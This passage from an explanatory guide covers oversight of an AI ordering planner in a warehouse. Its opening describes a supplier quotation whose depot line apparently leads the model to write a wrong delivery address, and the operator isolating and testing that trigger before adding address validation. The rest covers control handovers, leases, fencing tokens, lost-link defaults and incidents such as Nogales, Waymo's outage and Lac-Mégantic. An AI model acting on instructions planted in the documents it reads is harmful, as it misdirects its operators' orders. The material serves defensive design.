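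The same quotation led to five wrong orders and three correct ones, so the model's reading of it probably varies. The operator sets up a copy on a separate computer. It has a new key to the model and no other credentials, and the lock on the real planner remains in force. She gives the copy the recorded quotation ten times, and it writes the depot's address six times. She then deletes the depot line, changes nothing else, and gets ten correct addresses. If the line made no difference and the error rate were still 60%, ten correct results in a row would have a probability of

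0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001.

The depot line is therefore very likely the trigger. But a supplier can put anything in a quotation, and the more serious fault is that the ordering program accepts whatever address the model writes. A programmer changes the program to reject any address that isn't on the warehouse's own list. With the lock still in force, they replay one of the faulty requests using a dummy supplier, and the new program rejects the order. The check is ordinary code and gives the same result every time for the same input and address list, so one replay is enough for that request. They also replay the seven correct orders to make sure the program accepts them.

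Next, a copy of the planner runs for an hour with its outputs recorded. The copy can read current stock levels but can't place orders, and the real planner and its queue remain locked. The copy writes 14 orders. The ordering program rejects two that carry the depot's address and passes the other 12, which match what staff would have ordered.

The operator still doesn't know whether the supplier's system will accept orders from the changed program. She lifts the lock on ordering for one test, using a credential that is valid for a single order of up to 20 dollars. The planner, the queue and the robots stay locked while a colleague sends a recorded order for ten boxes through the new program. The supplier confirms the order with the correct address. She revokes the credential, checks that the supplier now refuses it, and restores the full lock. She has found the cause, but no one has yet decided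 whether to release the planner.

### Resuming work after a pause

By now the planner has been off for more than three hours, with several jobs half finished. Restarting them from the beginning would repeat completed steps, which may include placing an order. One solution is a journal, a permanent record of each step an agent completes. Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026), a vendor's description of such software, gives the example of an insurance claim that three people had approved before a bug in the currency conversion stopped it. After fixing the bug, staff restart the claim at the conversion. The software takes the results of earlier steps from the journal, so nobody has to approve the claim again.

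A journal is less useful if the program stopped in the middle of a step, for example after the supplier accepted an order but before the planner recorded it. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends treating such an operation as pending until someone has inspected its actual state. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested a system that follows a similar rule. It ended a program at different moments and had a new one decide whether to continue. The new program continued in all five trials when the old one had saved both its result and a final record. It never continued when the result existed without the final record, in which case someone has to reconcile the result with the record.

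A complete journal can still be out of date. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, argue that a saved state may not be a suitable place to resume. The latest version of a document may have failed a check that an earlier version passed, and an approval may have expired. In an example from *Safe to Resume?* (2026), an employee leaves the company after an agent has saved its list of recipients. If staff restore the agent from that state, it can send confidential documents to the former employee.

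Agents often don't notice when a file changes after they have read it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that read in a shop's files that orders of 100 or more qualified for free shipping. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50, but the agent still said that an order of 60 didn't qualify. In a 40-question test, the researchers let three models read altered files and then restored the correct text. The models answered 20, 15 and 24 questions correctly, compared with all 40 when the files hadn't changed. Warning them that a file had changed raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31. All three models scored 40 with software that replaced the outdated text or made them reread the file.

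The test covered only local files, where software can easily detect a change. A supplier may change a price without notice, so after a long pause the planner should recheck all prices, stock levels and permissions before acting on them. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that staff should enforce this in the software, since telling the model that something may have changed isn't enough.

Reading again works best when the new information stays true long enough to act on. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) had an agent click on a balloon that moved across a screen. At a low speed, the agent's original click always hit the balloon, but when it looked again and made a new decision, the delay made it miss every time. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed where it was, a new decision worked in 99% of trials. Prices usually stay the same for an hour, but robots keep moving, so the robots should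 remain stopped until the planner has read their positions and worked out new routes.

For the moving balloon, the best method was to keep the decision and update the coordinates just before the click. This method fails when the decision is out of date. Suppose the planner still has a pending order for 500 boxes, but staff bought 500 by hand at 15:00. Updating the price would correct the price, but the planner would still order boxes the warehouse already has.

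## Handing control between on-site staff and remote operators

At 17:30 the planner is still locked. A short test drive has confirmed that robot 17's axle is bent, and the technician wants to move the robot 15 metres to an open bay, where he can set down its shelf and replace the axle. So far the remote operator has held control authority, the right to command the robot at a given moment. She now has to pass that right to him, which is called a handover.

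People can also hand over a lock, for example when the lock holder's shift ends. This is separate from handing over control of a robot, so the technician can drive robot 17 while the operator keeps her lock on the planner and the other 39 robots.

### What each side can see

| Question | Technician in the aisle | Operator in the remote centre |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone close to the robot? | Can look, and can call out | Sees only what the cameras cover |
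| Is the robot damaged? | Can see, hear and smell it | Has fault codes and sensor readings |
| Why did the planner send it here? | Usually can't tell | Has the logs and the saved state |
| Do other robots have the same fault? | Knows about those in view | Can compare all five sites |

The Cruise collision shows how much each side can miss. The remote centre at first described it as minor. Someone at the kerb would probably have seen the woman under the car, but couldn't have known that the software was about to make the car pull over. A good handover therefore passes on information as well as the right to give commands.

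### The steps of a handover

1. The person in control offers it, naming the machine and the person who is to take over.
2. The two talk through where the machine is, what is wrong with it, who is nearby, which actions are still in flight and which locks are in force. The receiver repeats the important points.
3. The receiver sets the new controls to match what the machine is doing, so that nothing changes at the moment of transfer.
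4. The receiver accepts aloud or on the screen, for example with "I have control of robot 17".
5. The system makes the transfer and shows both people the same name. The new holder then checks that the controls work.
6. If nobody accepts before a deadline, the offer lapses and control stays with the person who made it.

The last step needs to be settled in advance, because the alternatives are worse. If control passed automatically after two minutes, the person receiving it might not have read the message. If the operator gave up control as soon as she offered it, nobody would hold it while she waited for a reply. That would be a control gap, a period in which nobody able to act holds control authority or a stopped system is not secured. If the person making the offer can't carry on, the machine should go to its safe state.

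Matching the controls is easy to skip when someone is in a hurry, and on most days nothing happens as a result.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a drone pilot in Arizona switched control of his aircraft from one console to another and unknowingly shut down its engine. *Brief of Accident* (2007), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what happened from interviews and recorded data. The aircraft was a Predator B with a 66-foot (20-metre) wingspan, owned by US Customs and Border Protection. The pilot worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, and was flying it from a ground station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista.

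The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Each had a "condition lever". On whichever console was flying the aircraft, the lever's forward position kept the engine's fuel valve open, the middle position closed it, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually stood in the middle, which locked the iris. If that console took over the flying with its lever still in the middle, the lever would cut off the engine's fuel.

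The consoles had been freezing for months. A station log listed 16 lockups since 12 December, including two shortly before this flight. A technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles, both then worked, and the aircraft took off at 18:51. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, accepts such a swap as a way to find a fault but not as a repair, because it may move the fault to the backup console.

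The pilot took over from a colleague at 03:00, after a briefing he described as normal. About half an hour later the first console froze, and he decided to move to the second. The Border Patrol agent gave up his seat and left the station.

The checklist for switching consoles covered five settings. The pilot said he had verified the first two, which were to turn on the stability system and set the ignition to "hot". The other three were to match the levers on the new console to those on the old one, but he didn't match them. He wasn't using the checklist and told investigators that he was in a hurry. The checklist also called for a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back. Under the agency's procedures, the avionics technician should have acted as co-pilot for the switch. He was in the station and twice advised the pilot to switch consoles, but never took on that role.

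The recorded data show how quickly the mistake took effect:

| Time | What the recording shows |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The condition lever is in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-failure warning appears on a lower display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture is lost |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | All remaining data and video are lost |

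The pilot had two minutes between the engine warning and the loss of data. He noticed that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The second console's main display wasn't showing engine data, which camera operators don't need. The lower display showed the warning among several others, in no order of urgency, and the station used the same tone for every fault. The technician heard the tone and thought the satellite link had failed.

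The pilot concluded that the second console had frozen too. He and the technician switched off the ground transmitter, because the aircraft was programmed to climb and follow a set route if it lost contact. Without engine power it couldn't climb, and it soon sank too low for the station's radio to reach it. It had already shut down its satellite link to save battery power. The pilot had telephoned his former instructor, who was in a building across the ramp. The instructor arrived shortly after the transmitter was switched off, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong position. At about 03:50 the aircraft hit the ground within 100 yards (90 metres) of a house. Nobody was hurt.

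The second console had worked throughout. According to the NTSB, the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly.

The board named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the station as probable causes. The border agency had verbally approved him to fly only if an instructor was physically present. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no condition lever, and 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed five items in his training for the Predator B, including the handover procedures on the ground and in the air.

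The pilot skipped a step, but the design made that step far too important. In July 2004, the engine of a similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard had stopped after its crew switched operating positions, but the crew restarted it. A change proposed after the Nogales crash would block a transfer whenever the lever positions didn't match. The board couldn't judge how well the change worked because the agency and the manufacturer hadn't yet released the design details. It recommended that the agency have the aircraft modified to prevent inadvertent shutdowns.

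A block like this might have delayed the pilot by a few seconds and saved the aircraft. Comparing the new console's settings with the aircraft itself, rather than with the old console, would be safer still. The old console may have frozen, which is often the reason for the transfer, and its last recorded settings may be wrong.

The two handovers that night also needed different precautions. At 03:00 a new person took over the same console, so the main requirement was a briefing. The 03:32 handover moved the same person to a different console, where the lever had to be matched to the previous console's setting, which a briefing could not do. When the operator hands robot 17 to the technician, both the person and the controls change, so they need to hold a briefing and match the control settings.

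### One point of control

Two people who can both command a robot may give it conflicting commands. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, deals with this through a single point of control. When someone takes local control of a robot, commands from elsewhere can't start it moving. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the first part of the current edition, lists this among the robot's safety functions, along with speed monitoring and the enabling switch. People's lives may therefore depend on it, and a menu setting that anyone can change would be a poor way to provide it.

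According to ANSI, each position of the robot's mode selector should permit only one control or operating mode. An access code can replace the selector's key, but a key is better for the technician because two people can know the same code.

Giving control to either station can lock out the other. ROS's *Operation modes*, a guide to software that connects Universal Robots arms to the Robot Operating System, describes a local mode in which the hand-held control is the only point of control. In remote mode, the hand-held control is locked and can't start any motion, including "freedrive", which lets a person push the arm by hand. A technician who picks up the hand-held control in an emergency may therefore have to change the mode before moving the arm away from somebody, which is worth practising. An emergency stop, however, should work whichever station has control.

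The warehouse can borrow this rule, but the standard might not require it to. The second part of ISO (2025) defines an industrial robot as having a manipulator, such as an arm, and excludes the hazards that arise when a robot moves around on a mobile platform or driverless truck. Robot 17 drives and lifts shelves, so the warehouse would have to ask its supplier for an equivalent.

SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, has a similar rule for ships' engines. It allows remote control of propulsion from only one location at a time and requires an indicator at each location showing which one is in control. Crew can transfer control between the bridge and the machinery spaces only from the main machinery space or its control room, so someone on the bridge can't take control from someone beside the engine. The crew must also be able to control the engine locally if any part of the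 remote system fails.

SOLAS also requires a means of preventing the propeller's thrust from changing significantly during a transfer. This precaution was missing at Nogales. The treaty specifies the result rather than a list of levers to check, so the designer has to make the transfer smooth whatever position somebody has left the controls in.

In its work on a code for autonomous ships, the International Maritime Organization has allowed several masters, including masters ashore, to be responsible for a ship during one voyage, but only one at a time.

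### Driverless cars

Remote staff can help a driverless car in two ways. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice, such as confirming that it may go round a parked lorry, while the car's software keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a communications link.

A remote assistant can take several seconds to answer if the car is waiting safely, because the software keeps control of the steering. A remote driver has to take over completely, so every delay in the link adds to the stopping distance. At 30 km/h, a combined delay of 0.3 seconds in sending the picture and the command adds 2.5 metres to the distance the car covers while the driver reacts. A company should therefore stop the car before a remote driver takes over, if traffic allows.

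In an emergency involving a driverless car, the on-site staff are police officers and firefighters, who have no login and may never have seen the car before. From 1 July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, requires companies to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and to fit each car that runs without a human operator on board with a two-way voice link to a remote operator. Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles drafted in 2025 give the company 30 seconds to respond over that link and also cover emergency workers' access to manual override systems.

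Officials can also send the company a message marking out an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

These times are reasonable for clearing a street but too slow for someone in danger. The Cruise taxi moved off again almost as soon as it had stopped. A firefighter who calls over the voice link also has to rely on someone else to act, much as a train passenger's alarm between stations only alerts the driver. An exterior control that could hold the car still, but not move it, would be faster. However, it would also attract pranksters, as the train alarms did, and a car stranded by a prank might block an ambulance.

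### When the two sides disagree

Suppose the technician wants to drive robot 17 out of the aisle and the operator thinks he should wait. When people are near the machine, the case for giving on-site staff precedence is strong. The technician can see what the cameras miss, he is the one who could be hurt, and he can act even if the link fails. In the original accident, the operator restarted the planner because she could see a backlog of orders but not the technician's hand.

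There are also some good arguments for giving the remote operator precedence. She may know that every robot with that morning's update has faulty steering, or she may see on camera a person at the far end of the aisle. Giving precedence to whoever is on site also favours anyone who gets hold of the key, including a thief. On-site staff may be under pressure to get lorries loaded, although the late orders on the operator's screen put pressure on her too.

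One solution is to rank the channels in advance. On the Predator B, the direct radio link had priority over the satellite link, and the aircraft ignored satellite commands while both links were active. This prevents contradictory commands, but the person whose channel has priority may be the less informed one.

Precedence should depend on the kind of decision. The technician should decide whether a robot moves while he is working on it. The operator should decide about the planner's credentials, its orders and anything that affects several sites, because the technician can't see the consequences of those decisions from the aisle. Either should be able to stop a robot, and neither should be able to cancel the other's stop. If the operator objects to the move, robot 17 should stay where it is until they agree or the shift manager decides, because finding out what she has seen is worth an hour's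 delay.

That arrangement works because robot 17 can safely stand still. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and halting a refinery badly can cause an accident. For such systems, the operating company has to name one person who decides when there is a disagreement, and the others should know beforehand who that is.

Local precedence should begin only when the technician takes control with the key; someone's presence in the building is not enough. Local precedence should not entitle the technician to remove the operator's lock.

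### Moving robot 17

The technician has put the battery back and is standing clear of the robot, which is holding up a 300-kilogram shelf. His colleague is at the end of the aisle to keep people out. The technician's lock and the remote operator's lock are both still in force. The two will hand over control with the locks on, so that a wrong setting can't move anything. The pilot at Nogales couldn't do this because his aircraft was flying. At this warehouse, an offer of control lapses after two minutes.

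| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 17:30:00 | The operator offers the technician control of robot 17 |
| 17:32:00 | He is talking to his colleague and hasn't answered; the offer lapses and she keeps control |
| 17:35:00 | She reaches him by telephone and offers again |
| 17:35:10 | She briefs him on the locks and the fault codes; he tells her about the axle, the raised shelf and his colleague's position |
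| 17:35:50 | He selects robot 17 on his hand-held control; the software refuses the transfer because the lift switch is set to "down" |
| 17:36:05 | He moves the switch to "up", and the settings now match |
| 17:36:10 | He says "I have control of robot 17" and turns the key on the robot to "local" |
| 17:36:12 | His display and her screen both show his name |
| 17:36:20 | They lift their locks on robot 17 only |
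| 17:36:30 | She sends the robot a command to move ten centimetres, and it refuses |
| 17:36:40 | He begins to drive |

The lift switch in the warehouse corresponds to the condition lever. Somebody had left the switch at "down" after an earlier job. Without the check, the shelf would have started descending in the middle of the aisle as soon as the locks came off.

The operator must send the test command after the locks are removed. While they are on, they block the command whether or not the key works, so the test would not check the key. The technician stays clear until the operator has tried the command, in case the robot carries it out.

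The second attempt takes 100 seconds from the offer to the first movement. The missed offer adds five minutes, which does no harm because the robot is standing still. If it were moving, the operator should stop it before offering control, because two minutes is far too long to leave it moving while waiting for an answer.

At 250 millimetres a second, the drive takes one minute. The technician sets down the shelf and removes the battery, and both locks go back on. The system still lists him as having control, and he keeps the key, so nobody can send the robot a job when the battery goes back in.

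The warehouse should record the telephone call. After the Nogales crash, the NTSB found that nobody had recorded the pilot's later telephone conversations with air traffic controllers and others, which hampered its investigation. It recommended recording all such conversations, including those between pilots.

### Shift changes and group work

The technician's shift ends at 18:00, but the new axle won't arrive until about 19:00. OSHA's lockout rule requires specific procedures to maintain protection through the shift change, including an orderly transfer of locks between the departing and arriving employees. The employer's written procedure must also set out the steps for transferring a lock and who is responsible for it.

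The rule doesn't prescribe an order for the two locks, but overlapping them is the simplest way to comply. The evening technician arrives at 17:50 and looks at the robot with the outgoing technician. At 17:55 she adds her own lock, then presses the robot's start button to check that nothing moves. He removes his lock at 17:58. If he had removed it at 17:55 and she had added hers at 17:58, the robot would have had no personal lock on it for three minutes. If she is late, his lock should stay on. Removing the lock of someone who has gone home requires a separate procedure.

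She also needs to hear about more than what has changed. At Nogales, the border agency and its contractor had come to treat frozen consoles as routine and cleared them by switching the power off and on. People can easily leave a fault they are used to out of a briefing, so the departing technician should mention known faults, even old ones, and anything he tried that didn't work. He should also tell her that the lock record still lists an intruder as possible, and what evidence now makes that unlikely.

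The remote operator's shift shouldn't end at the same time as the on-site technician's. If her shift runs until 18:30, she can still answer the new technician's questions about a fault she has followed since 14:00.

When a group services a machine, OSHA requires a procedure that protects each worker as well as a personal lock would. One authorized employee takes primary responsibility for a set number of workers and must be able to find out which of them are still exposed to the machine. If several crews are involved, one person coordinates the lockout for the whole job. Workers remove their personal locks only when they stop working on the machine, so it can't restart until everyone has finished.

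Suppose the evening technician, a colleague and an engineer from the robot's manufacturer are all working on robot 17 while a programmer changes the ordering program. The remote operator can coordinate the software work, but she would be a poor choice to take responsibility for the people at the robot, because she can't see whether the engineer still has an arm inside it. The evening technician can see this, so she should lead the work at the robot. The warehouse should also name one coordinator for both groups, probably the shift manager.

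If the engineer's employer has stricter lockout rules than the warehouse, OSHA requires the warehouse to make sure its own employees understand and follow them. That includes the remote operator if the warehouse employs her. However far she is from the robot, she needs to know what the engineer has forbidden before she sends it another command.

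## Preventing gaps and conflicts in control

While the operator and the technician handed over robot 17, one of them was always in control and able to act. Control of a running system can still fail in four ways, each with different signs.

| Failure | How it shows | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds control | Alarms and questions go unanswered, because each side assumes the other is dealing with them | An operator's computer crashes while her robots are moving |
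| Two parties hold control | The machine gets contradictory commands, and two screens show different names | A console reconnects after a network fault and still lists a robot that the technician has taken over |
| The holder can't act | The right name is on the screen, but requests pile up or commands get no reply | Thirty robots are waiting for one operator |
| The system is stopped but not secured | Often not at all, until something moves | A robot's lift holds up a shelf only as long as the battery lasts |

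Two parties holding control at the same time is a conflict, and the other three failures are gaps in control. An unsecured system is the hardest to notice, because a stopped machine looks the same whether or not anything is preventing it from restarting.

### Control that lapses

An operator whose computer has crashed can't tell the robots that she has gone. To handle this, the control program, which tracks who commands each robot, can grant her a lease, meaning control that expires unless her computer keeps renewing it. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed this method for computers that keep local copies of shared files. If a computer with a lease stopped responding, the file server only had to wait for the lease to expire before letting someone else change the file.

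Suppose a robot with a two-second lease is driving at 1.5 metres a second when the operator's computer crashes, just after a renewal. The robot travels 3 metres before the lease expires. If it then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs another 1.1 metres to stop, so it covers about 4.1 metres unsupervised. Its own sensors should still stop it if somebody is in the way.

A shorter lease reduces this distance but causes more needless stops, because radio messages sometimes get lost. The table assumes that each of the 40 robots should receive a renewal every 0.6 seconds and that 1% of renewals are lost at random.

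| Lease | Distance before braking | Lost renewals in a row that stop a robot | Needless stops in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.5 metres | 1 | About 2,400 an hour |
| 2 seconds | 3 metres | 3 | About one every four hours |
| 4 seconds | 6 metres | 6 | One in more than 400 years |

The last figure is far too optimistic, because real losses come in bursts. A robot behind steel shelving may miss every message for several seconds. More frequent renewals are often better than a longer lease. With a renewal every 0.3 seconds, a one-second lease again ends only after three losses in a row. The fleet would then have a needless stop about every two hours, with half the distance and twice the radio traffic of the longer lease.

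Leases on files can be longer. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, keeping copies consistent with a ten-second lease took a tenth as many messages as constant checking, and longer leases saved few more. But long leases slow recovery. A control program that crashes may lose its record of who held which leases, so after restarting it should wait as long as the longest lease it has granted before giving control to anyone new.

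### When clocks disagree

Suppose a lease ends at 17:40:02, but the robot's clock is half a second slow. At 17:40:02 the control program gives control of the robot to the technician, but the robot keeps following the operator's commands for another half-second, travelling 0.75 metres. If the clock were half a second fast, the robot would give up each lease early and make more unnecessary stops.

Gray and Cheriton's solution is for the holder to count on less time than it was promised:

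usable lease = lease granted − (message travel time + 2 × processing time) − allowance for clock error.

If a message takes 0.05 seconds to travel and 0.01 seconds to process at each end, and the clocks may differ by 0.1 seconds, a two-second lease is usable for

2 − (0.05 + 2 × 0.01) − 0.1 = 1.83 seconds

after it arrives. If the answer is zero or less, the lease is worse than none, because the holder can't use it and everyone else still has to wait for it to end.

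Measuring elapsed time is safer than comparing times of day. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, warns that a computer's time of day can jump forwards by several minutes, or backwards, when someone corrects it. A counter of elapsed seconds doesn't jump, and two ordinary quartz counters drift apart by less than a millisecond in two seconds.

Adding more servers doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kleppmann examines Redlock, a method in which a program holds a lock once a majority of five servers have granted it. Suppose one program gets the lock from servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, so the lock expires early there and C grants it to a second program, which also gets it from D and E. Both programs now hold the lock. Redlock's designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, published a rebuttal. Kleppmann said it made some good points but stood by his conclusions.

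### Refusing commands from an earlier holder

Even with perfect clocks, an old command can arrive late. Kleppmann cites an incident at the software company GitHub in which a network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. A program can also freeze, sometimes for minutes, while the computer frees memory, then carry on as if no time had passed. Checking the lease just before sending a command doesn't prevent this, because the program may freeze between the check and the command.

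The remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time control changes hands. Every command carries its sender's number, and the equipment rejects any command whose number is lower than the highest it has received. For example, the operator controls robot 23 with token 41 and sends it down an aisle, but the command is delayed in the network. The technician takes over with token 42 and drives the robot to a workbench. When the operator's command arrives 90 seconds later, the robot rejects it because 41 is lower than 42.

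This protection begins only when the robot receives the new number. Until then, the robot will still accept 41, even if the control program has issued 42. The control program should therefore send 42 to the robot first and show the technician's name only after the robot confirms. The robot has to keep the number in permanent memory, or it will lose 42 when someone takes out the battery. The control program must never reuse old numbers, even after staff restore it from a backup.

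Stop commands should be an exception. If the operator sees a person in front of robot 23, the robot should obey her authenticated stop even though her token is old.

Adding tokens to existing software can be fairly easy. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Google's programmers did it with two extra statements and one extra number in each request. But whatever carries out the command has to check the token. The warehouse can't make a supplier do that, so its own ordering program should check the token before it sends anything out.

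The control program also needs a backup, because if it failed, nobody could take control. Chubby usually runs on five servers, which elect one of themselves as master. Burrows reported that two recent elections had taken four and six seconds, but some took as long as 30. If the warehouse's control program took that long to recover, every robot with a two-second lease would stop in the meantime, which is inconvenient but safe, provided the robots can stay where they stop.

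### When too many machines ask for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the street. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of the stopped cars with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller power cuts. During a larger power cut one Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added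 to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

This is the company's own account, and it omits the number of stalled cars and how long they waited. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Roy, 2025), a Reuters analysis, reports that California regulators were looking into the incident a week later and cites experts who want regulation of remote operations. Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise collision, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo's explanation largely supports him, since the cars behaved as designed and the company couldn't respond to them all in time.

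A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 120 robots at the remote centre's five sites call for help at the same moment, and five operators each need a minute per robot. They clear five robots a minute, so the last robot moves after

120 / 5 = 24 minutes.

A robot waits 11.5 minutes on average before an operator looks at it. Yet on an ordinary day, if each robot calls once every four hours, the centre gets one call every two minutes and its operators are busy only 10% of the time. A manager who saw that figure might well decide to employ fewer operators.

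If the cause persists, the robots will call again. Suppose each one needs another confirmation ten minutes after it restarts. The operators release five robots a minute, so about 50 are running at any time while the other 70 stand still. Keeping 80 robots parked from the start would work better, because the remaining 40 would make at most about 3.6 calls a minute, which five operators can handle.

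Operators could also answer requests from several robots at once. If the 120 robots are standing at 15 crossings, operators could clear them in three minutes by making one decision per crossing, although one wrong decision would then set eight robots moving. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. If operators answer requests in the order they arrive, they can spend several minutes on robots that other robots are still blocking.

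Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the calls in the next power cut, but a flood or earthquake may raise questions nobody has prepared the cars for. The cars may also be unable to reach remote staff. The San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

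### The Lac-Mégantic disaster

Late on 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer working alone parked a train of 72 oil tank cars for the night on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, he set the hand brakes, which press on the wheels mechanically, on seven vehicles at the front. He also left the lead locomotive running, so its compressor kept the air brakes charged.

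The railway's rules required at least nine hand brakes on a train of that length and forbade crews to rely on air brakes to hold it. Crews also had to test the hand brakes with all the air brakes released. The engineer left the locomotives' air brakes on during his test, so it couldn't show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train.

The lead locomotive was smoking heavily. The engineer reported this, agreed with a rail traffic controller to leave the problem until morning, and took a taxi to his hotel. At 23:40 somebody reported a fire on the train. Firefighters put it out by shutting off the locomotive's fuel, then switched off the electrical breakers in its cab, following the railway's instructions. No other locomotive was running, so nothing was supplying air to the brakes.

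| Time | Pressure in the locomotives' brake cylinders (pounds per square inch) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23:58 | 69 | The engine stopped |
| 00:14 | 69 | The pressure began to fall by about 1 a minute |
| 00:58 | 27 | The train began to roll |
| 01:15 | 14 | The train reached 65 mph (105 km/h) and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic |
| 02:45 | 0 | The front locomotives, which had stopped on an uphill slope beyond the town, rolled back towards it |

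The oil exploded and burned, destroying 40 buildings. Forty-seven people died. The front locomotives hit others that had stopped behind them, and railway officials secured them at about 03:30 by tightening the hand brakes.

The firefighters were right to stop the engine, but someone then had to secure the train another way. The railway could not reach an employee with locomotive experience, so it sent a track foreman. He had no background in operating locomotives, according to the board's shorter *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The rail traffic controller he spoke to by telephone was a qualified locomotive engineer who had secured trains at Nantes before, but was in another town. They discussed the train's condition, and then the foreman and the firefighters left. When the board timed the work on a similar train, setting 18 hand brakes took only eight minutes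 longer than setting seven.

An automatic default that responds only to sudden changes can miss slow ones, as the train's default for losing air did. If the pressure in the pipe running along the train drops fast enough, a valve on each car applies that car's brakes from its own reservoir. This time the air leaked too slowly to trigger the valves, and the same thing happened in the board's tests on a similar train.

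The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in the warehouse. Suppose each robot needs battery power to hold a shelf up and uses 5% of a full charge an hour to do it. A robot that stopped at 14:05 with 20% left would start to lower its shelf at 18:05, just after the on-site shift change. Staff should set such loads down or support them mechanically soon after the stop. Until then, the lock record should state how long each robot can hold its load.

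### What a machine should do when the link fails

A lost-link default is what a machine does automatically when it loses contact with whoever controls it. Many process plants move towards their safe state when they lose power or a signal. Perez notes that this is common industry practice but not required by the relevant standard. On a robot, power can hold the brake off so that a spring applies it when the power is lost. The locomotives at Lac-Mégantic worked the opposite way, since their air brakes needed pressure to hold.

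The 1898 railway rule to treat silence after a detonator as danger was also a lost-link default. When a train stopped on the line, its guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile (1.2 kilometres), unless he reached a signal box first, and lay detonators for the next train as he went. By the time that train arrived, the guard might have been hurt or out of sight in fog, so it would have been wrong to take his silence as permission to go on.

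The rule worked because a driver who heard the explosion knew to expect another signal. On an ordinary stretch of line, he could infer nothing from silence. Lease renewals solve this problem for a robot because they are due every 0.6 seconds, so it can stop if the silence lasts long enough. People can follow the same rule. If the technician asks over the radio whether an aisle is clear and gets no answer, he should assume that it isn't.

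Later railway crews clipped a wire across the two rails, which made the signalling system register the track as occupied and turn the signals behind the train to danger. This method didn't depend on the next driver hearing a warning.

Stopping isn't always the best default, so each part of the warehouse needs its own:

| Part | When the link fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in an aisle | It brakes and keeps its load supported | It can stand there safely for a while |
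| Robot crossing a fire exit | It clears the exit slowly, using its own sensors, then stops | People may need the exit |
| Ordering program | It holds new orders | Late boxes usually cost less than wrong ones |
| Battery charger | It keeps charging and switches itself off when the battery is full | The robots may need the charge to hold their loads |

When the link returns, the robots should stay stopped until the operator has checked where each one is and taken out a new lease with a new token. Otherwise a link that keeps cutting out would make the robots stop and start without warning. If all 40 stop at once, she faces the same queue as Waymo's staff did, so the technicians need a way to move robots by hand control without the link.

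### Keeping dependent work going

Locking the planner also stops work that people expected it to do. In Perez's desalination scenario, people have no backup after someone halts the AI agent. Shortages of this kind can also happen without AI, as when a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026.

Lawmakers have paid little attention to the harm that stopping an AI system could cause. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required a developer to consider whether shutting down its model could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that weighs such harm.

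The first task is to find out what depends on the system. In ITPro, Guccione advises companies to list the business processes that use AI models, the models' providers, and the data and systems connected to the models. For the warehouse, the list would include restocking, robot traffic and the loading bay's timetable. It might also include a weekly stock report that someone in another building relies on.

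Each important process needs a manual fallback, a way for people to do the work without the AI system. It has to be workable with the staff available. The planner receives 75 restocking requests an hour, and a clerk can handle perhaps 15. Two clerks would fall behind by 45 an hour, leaving 180 requests waiting after four hours. If only one request in five is urgent, a single clerk can keep up with the urgent ones. The fallback should therefore explain how to recognise urgent requests and let the others wait.

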